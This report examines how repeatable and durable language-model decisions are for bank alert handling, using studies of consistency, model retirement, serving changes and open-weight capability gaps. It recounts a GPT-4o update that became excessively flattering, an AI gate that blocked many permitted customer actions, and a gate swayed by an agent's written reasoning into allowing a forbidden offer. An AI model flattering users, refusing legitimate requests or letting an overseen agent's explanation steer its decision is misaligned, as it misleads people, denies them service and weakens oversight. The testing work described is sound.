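*DFAH-Bench* also contains a larger test of the same problem. In a simulated bank, an AI customer service agent proposes actions such as changing a customer's email address. A second AI system, the gate, must allow the action, block it or ask for review if evidence is missing. Khatchadourian compared two gates. One was DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a general language model that wrote out its decision. The other was Jev, a commercial service that can only choose from fixed categories and gives a probability for each.

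He built 108 situations from written rules, so that each had a correct answer, and sent each one to both gates three times.

| Measure | DeepSeek gate | Jev gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between repeats | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Decisions that matched the rules | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations wrong every time | 9 | 46 |
| Permitted actions blocked | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |
| Actions allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
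| Forbidden actions allowed | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |

A bank that chose a gate by repeatability would choose Jev, which was wrong almost half the time. Many of these errors were not dangerous, because Jev answered "block" instead of "review" and both stop the action. Jev also never allowed a forbidden action, whereas the DeepSeek gate did so twice. But Jev allowed a third of the actions for which evidence was missing. A customer whose legitimate request it blocked could also ask again and get the same refusal. The correct answers came from Khatchadourian's coding of the rules, which no outside expert checked.

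Jev, the more repeatable gate, was also more sensitive to formatting. Khatchadourian took 44 requests and changed the spacing and the order of fields in the data without changing the content. After allowing for each gate's ordinary variation between repeats, these edits changed Jev's decisions about 8 percentage points more often than the DeepSeek gate's. When he also renamed the internal labels of the tool calls, the difference was 10 points. Because the sample is small, the true difference could be from about 1 to 20 points.

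Irrelevant text could also sway Jev. In one hand-picked case, an agent proposed a referral offer after the offer had expired. Jev allowed the action in 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's written reasoning, but in only 1 of 20 that did not. The DeepSeek gate blocked all 40 requests. One case cannot show how common this is, but a bank that passes one model's explanation to another should test for it.

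When the gates controlled the agent in full conversations, it finished less work. The agent completed 121 of 270 scheduled tasks with only simple automatic checks, 81 with the DeepSeek gate and 70 with Jev. The gates' poor decisions caused only part of the drop, because the software refused very long requests before either gate received them.

### What a single deterministic run can hide

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) objects to determinism itself as a goal. It argues that a language model is a probability distribution over possible answers, so a tester who looks at one fixed answer per question learns little about the rest. If a model has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous answer, one greedy run will usually miss it.

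For most uses, they consider a stable mix of answers over many runs, or a stable meaning, a better goal than identical output. They accept that exact determinism is valuable for finding bugs and checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

To support their case, the researchers tested 17 models on four older language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reworded the test items and measured how much of its accuracy each model kept, first with greedy decoding and then by randomly sampling ten answers and taking the most common one. Claude kept 79% to 82% of its accuracy with greedy decoding and 85% to 91% with the most common of ten answers.

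This comparison sets one answer against a vote among ten, which takes ten times as much computing and cancels out some random errors, so it does not isolate the effect of determinism. A bank could get ten varied answers and reproduce them exactly later by running a deterministic server with ten recorded seeds. The models are also old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

The warning about testing is stronger than the experiment. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites Miller's similar warning against evaluating models at temperature zero. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. If a tester averages many randomly sampled answers to each question, the scores have a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so it passes every question where its chance was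 above one half and fails the rest, which raises the variance to 1/4. The tester would then need three times as many questions to measure average accuracy as precisely, and could no longer tell a narrow pass from a safe one.

A bank's test results may not apply if it tests the model with different settings from those it uses in practice. If it uses greedy decoding on a deterministic server, a bad answer that sampling would give 5% of the time to one exact input never appears for that input. Similar inputs could still get bad answers, so the bank would learn more by rewording the restaurant alert than by rerunning it.

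Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful attack on a deterministic system works every time, so determinism also helps anyone who finds a weakness. A customer who learned which pattern of deposits the bank's model lets through could keep using that pattern.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* measures whether a model is right every time, not just whether it repeats the same answer. Kelly and colleagues ran each question, such as counting the mugs in a picture, six times on each model. They then estimated how often a model would be right at least once in four tries, on all four tries, and on all 16 tries at a group of related questions. The table gives the results for six of the models.

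| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four | Right on all four | Right on all 16 in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

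The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also the most consistent. It got only 0.4% of the questions right on some runs and wrong on others, compared with 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. All of these models ran with their providers' default settings, which usually include random sampling. A bank that wants repeatable decisions but can tolerate different wording might therefore get more consistency from a strong hosted model than from a weak one. However, the test did not include the models from the 2025 experiment, and the providers' small models are not the same as an open-weight model that a bank runs itself.

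Rerunning a question would reveal only some of the failures. On average, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and a determinism test would not flag those. The rest came from questions it got right in some runs and wrong in others.

The questions within a group were about equally hard, yet models that failed one rarely failed the others. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Together, the models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries but made only 11 errors on the other three questions combined. If a bank's model handles one restaurant's deposits correctly, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model will handle a similar restaurant's deposits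 correctly.

Models were more reliable when they reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got whole groups right 35% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 68% at its highest, and Gemini 4 Carbon went from 63% to 81%. But Yuan and colleagues found that longer reasoning also makes exact text harder to reproduce. A bank that insists on identical output may therefore be tempted to turn off longer reasoning, even though it makes decisions more dependable.

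Small models also accounted for 111 of the 132 failures that Kelly and colleagues found in simple text procedures, such as reordering letters. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. The equivalent in a bank's files would be a decision to escalate an alert accompanied by an explanation for closing it, which would trouble an auditor.

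These rates overstate how often models fail at ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during the test's development. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes about pictures, which matter little for a written alert. On text-only groups, the nine best models were right on all 16 tries between 83% and 97% of the time. People working without tools correctly answered 91% of the questions they tried.

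### Agents on longer tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on longer jobs. One set of 165 tasks required web research and work with files. The other set had 26 airline customer service tasks, after the researchers dropped 24 that contained errors. Each agent did each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

Accuracy rose steadily over two years of model releases, but reliability improved only slightly. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed in another run. They tended to pick the same types of action in each run but in a different order, much as in Khatchadourian's results. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are at least a generation old, so the figures may understate what agents can do now.

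On these tasks, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. The consistency score probably contributes too, since an agent that always fails also counts as consistent. The researchers make a similar point about hard tasks, where some models became more consistent, probably because they failed so regularly. These results seem to conflict with those of Kelly and colleagues, who gave credit only for correct answers and found that small models scored far lower than large ones.

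Most agents recovered when the researchers made tools time out or return errors a fifth of the time. They had more trouble with reworded instructions. For each task, another model wrote five versions of the instructions with the same meaning. Most of the recent models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several dropped sharply on the web research. The airline system offers only a few possible actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On the open web, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may follow a completely different search. This is another reason for a bank to give an agent a fixed list of checks, whichever model the bank uses.

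Rabanser and colleagues had the agents rate their confidence after each task. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better than older ones did. But on the airline tasks, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at identifying which tasks they had failed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who checks its work, but a bank cannot yet rely on the agent's confidence ratings to identify the 10% of alerts that its staff need to check.

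## How often hosted models change

A test result holds only for the model version the bank tested, and most hosted models released in 2025 have lasted between one and two years. Until the provider retires a version, a customer can keep the same weights by naming that version in each request. The provider can still change the software around the weights, and the newest models no longer accept some settings that made outputs more repeatable.

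### What pinning fixes

A pinned version, or snapshot, is one fixed release of a hosted model that the customer names in each request. Providers also offer names, sometimes similar-looking, that they update to point to the newest release. A request for "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" always went to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated September 29, 2025, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" went to the newest release of that model. Anthropic typically updated these short names within a week of a new release and recommended the dated names for production.

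Since the 4.6 generation, Claude models have had no date in their names, but each name still refers to a single release, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. "claude-sonnet-4-6" therefore always refers to the same release, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-5" could be switched to a different one. Because the two names have the same format, a bank has to look up whether a name is fixed.

OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates to "chat-latest" between June 24 and November 24, 2026, so a bank using it would have had to repeat its tests every six to nine weeks. OpenAI recommends its other models for production.

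Pinning a model fixes its weights but not all of the software used to serve it. Anthropic does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model, but it may change the router that directs requests to servers, the safety classifiers that screen those requests, and the software that picks tokens. These updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. If a pinned model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers such an update the most likely cause.

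Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and other developers through its Azure cloud. It says that once a model is generally available, meaning ready for production, its weights are fixed and security patches "don't affect outputs". This can hardly mean that the text stays identical, since Microsoft also warns that outputs can vary between runs.

### How much warning customers get

The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI and Microsoft.

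| Provider | Minimum notice before retirement | Lifetime of a generally available model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Not fixed; tentatively at least a year for the newest models |
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialized variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Not fixed |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Date set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Normally 18 months, but about 12 for several recent GPT models |

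Customers should plan on getting only the minimum notice before a model is retired. Anthropic gave six months' notice for Claude 2 in early 2025, but each of its six retirement announcements since December 2025 has given 60 to 62 days. A bank that needs three months to validate a replacement would have to start before the announcement.

Providers may give less notice than their stated minimum. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, giving three months' notice instead of the stated six. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in the announcement.

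Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a model retires, because a better option might appear after an earlier choice. Customers who reserve computing capacity in a particular region may have only about 30 days to test the replacement there.

Requests to an Anthropic model fail after the model is retired. Azure's standard service can instead move customers to a newer model. When two 2024 versions of GPT-4o retired there on March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved their users to GPT-5.1. On Azure Government, its separate cloud for US public agencies and their contractors, Microsoft moved users of one of the same versions to GPT-4.1. Customers can turn off these upgrades, but then the service stops working on the retirement date. Turning them off is probably safer for a bank's alerts, because staff will notice a failed request sooner than an answer from a model they have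 not tested.

Extensions past a model's retirement date are hard to get. Microsoft grants none, though OpenAI may in some cases sell a customer dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point, but this doesn't give a bank a date to provide to an examiner.

### Whether the model outlasts the question

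The examiner in the restaurant example asks about a decision that is 18 months old. If a model is available for L months, the bank can rerun a decision that old only if the model made it in the first L − 18 months. Each lifetime in the table starts from the date in the version's name.

| Model and service | From | To | Lifetime | Decisions the bank could rerun 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
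| Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | None |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | None |
| GPT-4.1, Azure commercial | April 14, 2025 | October 14, 2026 | 18 months | Launch day only |
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | First 3 months |
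| GPT-4.1, Azure Government | April 14, 2025 | October 14, 2027 | 30 months | First 12 months |

These windows overstate the time available to a bank, because it would not use a model for real decisions on the day it came out. If testing took three months, OpenAI's window for GPT-4.1 would end before the bank made its first decision.

GPT-4.1 has three lifetimes because each service sets its own retirement date. The Azure dates come from schedules Microsoft had published by June 2026 for commercial customers and by May for government customers. A bank should not plan on the extra year in Azure Government, because retirement dates there normally match the commercial ones, models often arrive later, and most banks could not use it anyway.

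Older models lasted longer. OpenAI kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 available for 40 months, by the dates in its *Deprecations*. Of the 11 retired Claude models with a date in their names, only Claude 3 Opus (22 months) and Claude 3 Haiku (25 months) lasted 18 months or more. On Azure, Microsoft used to guarantee a model for about a year and then moved to a fixed 18 months, but its June 2026 schedule lists only about 12 months for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

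A narrow model made by fine-tuning a hosted one, which means training it further on the customer's own examples, depends on the provider in the same way. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the original, and existing customers can no longer create new ones from January 6, 2027. On Azure, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 can run until October 14, 2027, a year longer than the original.

US banks must keep the records behind a suspicious activity report for five years, much longer than any of these model lifetimes. A bank that changed models every 14 months would use five models in that time, and the models that made most of the decisions in its files would no longer be available.

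### Settings that disappear

A bank can also lose settings it relies on while the model is still available. Anthropic removed temperature from the version of its programming interface (API) dated October 21, 2026, along with top-p and top-k, which limit the model's choice to the most probable tokens. A request that includes any of the three now returns an error on every model, according to Anthropic's *API versions*.

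A customer can stay on the previous version of the API, from June 2023, but this helps only with older models, because Claude 4.7 and later models reject any non-default temperature on that version too. On Anthropic's own service, that leaves four models that accept temperature zero: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5 retires on January 22, 2027, and under Anthropic's current dates the other three could be retired by late February.

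OpenAI restricted temperature earlier. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a developer who set the temperature to 0.2 got an error message stating that the model supported only the default value of 1. The developer posted the message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, where another user reported the same restriction on the o1, o3 and o4 reasoning models.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they turn reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so their users cannot set a temperature. A bank that wants greedy decoding from this family therefore has to give up reasoning, even though Kelly and colleagues found that reasoning makes models more consistently correct.

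The same restriction applies to token probabilities. A bank that has a model choose between "close" and "escalate" could use these probabilities to find borderline cases for staff to review. With GPT-6 Astra, it would have to find those cases some other way.

Temperature zero never guaranteed identical text on a shared server, so losing it matters less than it may seem. The loss mainly affects borderline alerts, where random sampling can change the decision. A bank can run each alert several times and take the most common decision, but this multiplies the cost.

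New models can also drop controls that a bank uses to impose a fixed workflow. With Claude Opus 5, a customer could force the model to call a particular tool, such as a sanctions search. Opus 5.5 returns an error if a customer tries this, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, which suggests describing in the prompt when the tool applies. The model might not follow such an instruction every time, so if the search is compulsory, the bank's own software should run it before calling the model.

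Default settings can change as well. Opus 5 reasons at high effort by default, and Opus 5.5 at medium. A bank that never set the effort level and changed only the model's name would also have changed how much the model reasons.

Providers can also withdraw the tools for testing models. OpenAI scheduled Evals, a service where customers could store and run tests of their models, to shut down on November 30, 2026. A bank that wants to compare a new model with an old one should therefore keep its own copies of the test cases and results.

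### When a different model answers

Some recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can block a request, for example because it might help someone write malware. Another Claude model can then answer instead of the one the customer requested. Anthropic says this happens automatically with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in its own apps, while API customers have to opt in.

A customer who opts in to fallback can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one. *Refusals and fallback* explains that Anthropic's choice depends on the type of refusal and may change over time. A bank would do better to name only models it has tested, or to leave fallback off and send any alerts the model refuses to its staff.

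The response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so a bank has to log that name as well as the one in its request. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, already records which model served each response, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

After a fallback, further requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This is easy to miss because no model declined those requests, so the responses don't contain the usual marker of a switch. A single answer can also come from two models, since the fallback model continues from the text so far if a classifier stops a streamed answer partway through.

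Few money-laundering alerts should resemble requests for malware, but a bank's audit requirements could cause refusals. One type of refusal applies to prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the response, which a bank might do by adding a "reasoning" field to each record for the examiner. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this type, so the bank would have to change its prompt. It could still ask for a short explanation and the evidence behind the decision, or request a summary of the reasoning through a separate setting.

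### Changes behind an unchanged name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this problem widely known. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Asked whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime, GPT-4 answered correctly 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. The share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study by Chen and colleagues confused behavior with ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. They found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Many of the June version's programs failed only because it put formatting marks around the code. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that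 were not prime, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

For a bank, a change in behavior can be as disruptive as a loss of ability. Software written to accept only the word "close" may fail if the model starts returning "Decision: close". But customers could avoid this change by pinning the March version, which OpenAI kept available until March 2026.

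Pinning would also have protected API customers from OpenAI's best-known bad update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but said it had released the update because other tests and a trial with users looked good.

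A fault in serving can affect even a model pinned to a dated version, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows. In August and September 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third disrupted how the software picked the most probable tokens. The weights were the same throughout, so naming a dated version did not help.

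The first of these faults shows how hard such changes can be to detect. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 when it began and 16% in the worst hour. Suppose a bank had rerun 20 old alerts each day, and each had the same independent chance of going to a wrong server. The chance that at least one did so would have been only 15% at the initial rate, compared with 97% (1 − 0.84²⁰) at the peak rate. Even if an alert did reach a wrong server, the answer might have looked normal.

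Smaller changes still happen. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their tests.

Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 3, 2026 state that text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the text as AI-generated. All three models were already in use. Watermarks usually work by slightly changing which tokens the software picks, and this one may be missing from Sonnet 4.6's text when a customer changes the temperature. The change therefore seems to be in how the models are served, and the notes do not indicate whether it affects the models' decisions.

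### What a frozen system needs

A bank that runs its own model also has to maintain the system around it. If the serving program has a flaw that lets an attacker take over the computer, the bank has to install the patch. The new software may round numbers differently, so the same weights could produce different text.

The bank could patch the system it uses every day and keep the old software on a machine with no network connection, solely for replays. If it patched every three months, it would be keeping 20 versions by the end of the five-year record-keeping period. It would also need working GPUs of the original type. A bank that only needs to reach the same decision could avoid most of this by rerunning a sample of old alerts after each patch and investigating any decisions that changed.

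Running an open-weight model on a cloud company's service removes some of this work, but the company can retire the model from its service. In June 2026 Microsoft listed Llama 3.1 405B for retirement that month and DeepSeek-V3.1 for July. Customers could still get the weights for either model and run them elsewhere, which is not possible with a retired Claude model.

A frozen model's knowledge also gets out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5's knowledge was most reliable up to January 2025, and its training data ended in July 2025, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*. By the time it retired, its reliable knowledge was 22 months old. Its training data could not have included the October 2025 guidance on suspicious activity reports from FinCEN and the banking agencies. A self-hosted model that a bank kept for five years would have a much larger gap.

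The bank can supply new rules and sanctions lists with each alert, as it should for any model. Other developments the model has missed, such as a new payment app or a new way of hiding the source of cash, are harder to make up for. Fine-tuning on recent cases might help, but it changes the weights, so the bank would have to test the result like a new release from a provider.

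## How much capability the more controllable models give up

A US bank must keep its reports of suspicious activity for five years, and hosted models are rarely available for even half that long. A bank that wants to keep one model for the whole period therefore has to run its own. In December 2026 the best model it can download is about three months behind the best hosted ones on a general index, and probably further behind on tests whose questions are secret. Choosing a small model gives up more capability. Freezing a model gives up none at first, but after about seven months the loss is as large as with self-hosting.

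### How far open-weight models trail

The leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on the Progress Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi 93 days behind hosted models, the time since Claude Fable 5.1 became the first publicly available hosted model to score at least that much. By December the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

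The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Among the earlier releases that Raschka lists, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

The research group Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best hosted one by an average of 8 points, or four months. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

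To calculate the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every score. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can pass even when the leading model is probably better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

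Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Under the strict test, it had caught up with GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not with Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Each score has a margin of error of several points, so under the lenient test Kimi K2.6 could also count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which would shorten the lag by about three months.

The strict figure also fits the gap in points better. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the 8-point gap equals almost seven months of progress.

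Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag on a single skill are longer than four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on scores on cybersecurity tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on such tasks at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On a test of understanding photos of furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

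### Why secret tests show a larger gap

Developers can tune a model to do well on a public benchmark, and the benchmark's questions may end up in the model's training data. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models do more of this tuning, so it warns that its estimate of how far those models lag may be too low. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

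A change to another index had a similar effect. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the score. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best hosted one widened from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the previous version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It scored 46 on the new version, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

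Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro but not yet released its weights. The best models a bank could download that week scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5 (Yang, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

No outside developer has trained on a bank's past alerts, so they are a private test. The estimates of the capability gap from private benchmarks are therefore probably a better guide for the bank than the gap of three or four months on general indexes. But alerts also differ from most benchmark questions, and the gap depends heavily on the kind of work.

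### The gap on different kinds of work

When Amazon (2026) released the weights of its model Ergo on December 1, it published comparisons with other open-weight and hosted models. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of them.

| Kind of work | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (hosted) | GPT-6 Astra (hosted) | GPT-5.5 (older, hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
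| Automating workflows (AutomationBench-AA) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
| Amazon's own held-out tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |

The two open-weight models scored slightly higher than the best hosted models on the first two tests and much lower on the other two. The workflow scores come from a public leaderboard. Amazon itself ran the other tests in the table. The held-out tasks come from Amazon's businesses, which may favor Ergo over the other open-weight models. Even so, Ergo trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 20 points on those tasks.

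These results also explain part of the 12-point gap on the Intelligence Index. Scientific research tasks make up 15% of that index, and Kimi scored 25.5 points lower than Claude Opus 5.5 on them. If Artificial Analysis got similar scores, that one test would account for almost 4 of the 12 points (0.15 × 25.5 = 3.8). A bank that sorts alerts has no use for most of that scientific research ability. The newsletter Interconnects notes more generally that an average can hide a dramatic difference on a single test.

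None of these tests covers regulated work. Sorting a bank's alerts resembles workflow automation more than scientific research, but it also resembles Amazon's held-out tasks, in that the data are new to every model. A bank would have to run both kinds of model on its own alerts to find out which comparison applies.

The length of a task matters as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluator METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated that they reach a given task length 4.4 months after hosted ones. The length that hosted models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla argues that either kind of model is adequate for tasks of under eight hours, which would include almost any alert. But Mozilla counts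 a model as able to handle a given length if the model succeeds half the time, and a bank needs a much higher success rate.

### If a bank rules out Chinese models

The four top-ranked large open-weight models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* are all from Chinese developers: Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The three leading models in April were also Chinese, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

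A bank may refuse to use these models for security or political reasons. Amazon advertises Ergo's rank among US open-weight models, which suggests it expects some customers to care where a model was made. The law could also change if a bank plans to keep one open-weight model for five years. In its September 2026 edition, Mozilla wrote that Washington had recently "debated a ban and declined it".

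In Raschka's figures, Ergo, the best US open-weight model, scored 323 on the Progress Index, a level that a hosted model had reached 177 days earlier. A bank that excluded Chinese models would therefore be about six months behind hosted models instead of three. Before Ergo came out on December 1, the bank would have had to choose an even weaker model.

When a bank hosts an open-weight model itself, its validators can run any test they like on the weights, but they cannot fully check what data the model was trained on. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data.

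### What a small model gives up

Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, so a bank would need a server with several large GPUs to run it. A bank that wants to use a single GPU has to choose a much smaller model.

OpenAI releases some of its hosted models in several sizes, so the capability lost by choosing a smaller model can be estimated separately from the capability lost by self-hosting. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for two generations of these models.

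| Release | Full model | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 145.6 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 156.1 | 148.7 | 146.2 |

In the newer generation, the mini model gave up 7 points and the nano model 10, or about six and eight months of progress at the recent rate. GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, a full-sized model that was then 11 months old. The scores are uncertain by several points, so these are rough figures.

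A small open-weight model gives up capability both because it is small and because it is open-weight. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the best hosted models. Large open-weight models take a few months.

A general index exaggerates the loss for a narrow model, because it covers many abilities that a narrow model never uses. A bank could train a small model further on, say, 20,000 past alerts and the analysts' final decisions. The model would learn which kinds of alerts the bank closes and which it escalates, and might do as well as a much larger model on ordinary cases. It would also learn the analysts' mistakes, so if they had regularly closed alerts about structured deposits, the model would do the same. On a new kind of scheme, it would have few examples to go on and less general knowledge than a larger model.

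Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* offers a partial comparison by testing two gates on bank work. Jev, the service that can only choose from fixed categories, matched the written rules much less often than the general language model. It did slightly better on clear prohibitions, but it often blocked permitted actions and was much worse at detecting missing evidence.

Jev is an off-the-shelf service, and a model trained on the bank's own cases might do better. But the pattern plausibly holds for alerts too. Nine deposits just under $10,000 are easy to recognize, but noticing that the customer's type of business is missing from the file takes more understanding.

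Small general-purpose models can also fail at simple steps, as Granite 4.1 did when it misapplied a numerical threshold in Khatchadourian's bookkeeping cases. A bank can avoid some of these errors by checking thresholds with ordinary software and using the model only for the part that needs judgment.

A fairer way to test narrowness would be to train a small model on one bank's past alerts and compare it with a current hosted model on alerts from later months. Investigators would judge the decisions without knowing which model made each one. Results for ordinary and unusual alerts should be separate, because an average dominated by ordinary alerts could hide a serious weakness on unusual ones.

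### What freezing costs over time

The cost of freezing depends on how fast new models improve. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a model that the bank froze t months ago will be behind by

gap = g + 14t / 12

where g is the gap on the day the bank froze the model. The best hosted model starts with no gap, so after 18 months it is 21 points behind. That is about the difference between the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (121.8) and o1 from December 2024 (142.8). An open-weight model that starts 8 points behind will be 29 points behind.

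| Frozen model | At the start | After 12 months | After 18 months | Average over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hosted model | 0 | 14 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Best open-weight model | 8 | 22 | 29 | 18.5 |

A bank that replaced its hosted model every 12 months would be 7 points behind on average. For most purposes, this average matters more than the final figure because the bank makes decisions throughout the period.

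Actual scores roughly match this calculation. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 when it came out in April 2025. Eighteen months later, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, and two other models scored higher, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A bank still using o3 would have been at least 19 points behind. A bank still using its own copy of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, which scored 142.2, would have been at least 24 points behind after 17 months.

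Self-hosting explains only part of this gap. A bank that pinned Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the 14 months it was available would have fallen 16 points further behind. That bank has to upgrade when the model is retired, but a bank running its own copy can keep putting it off.

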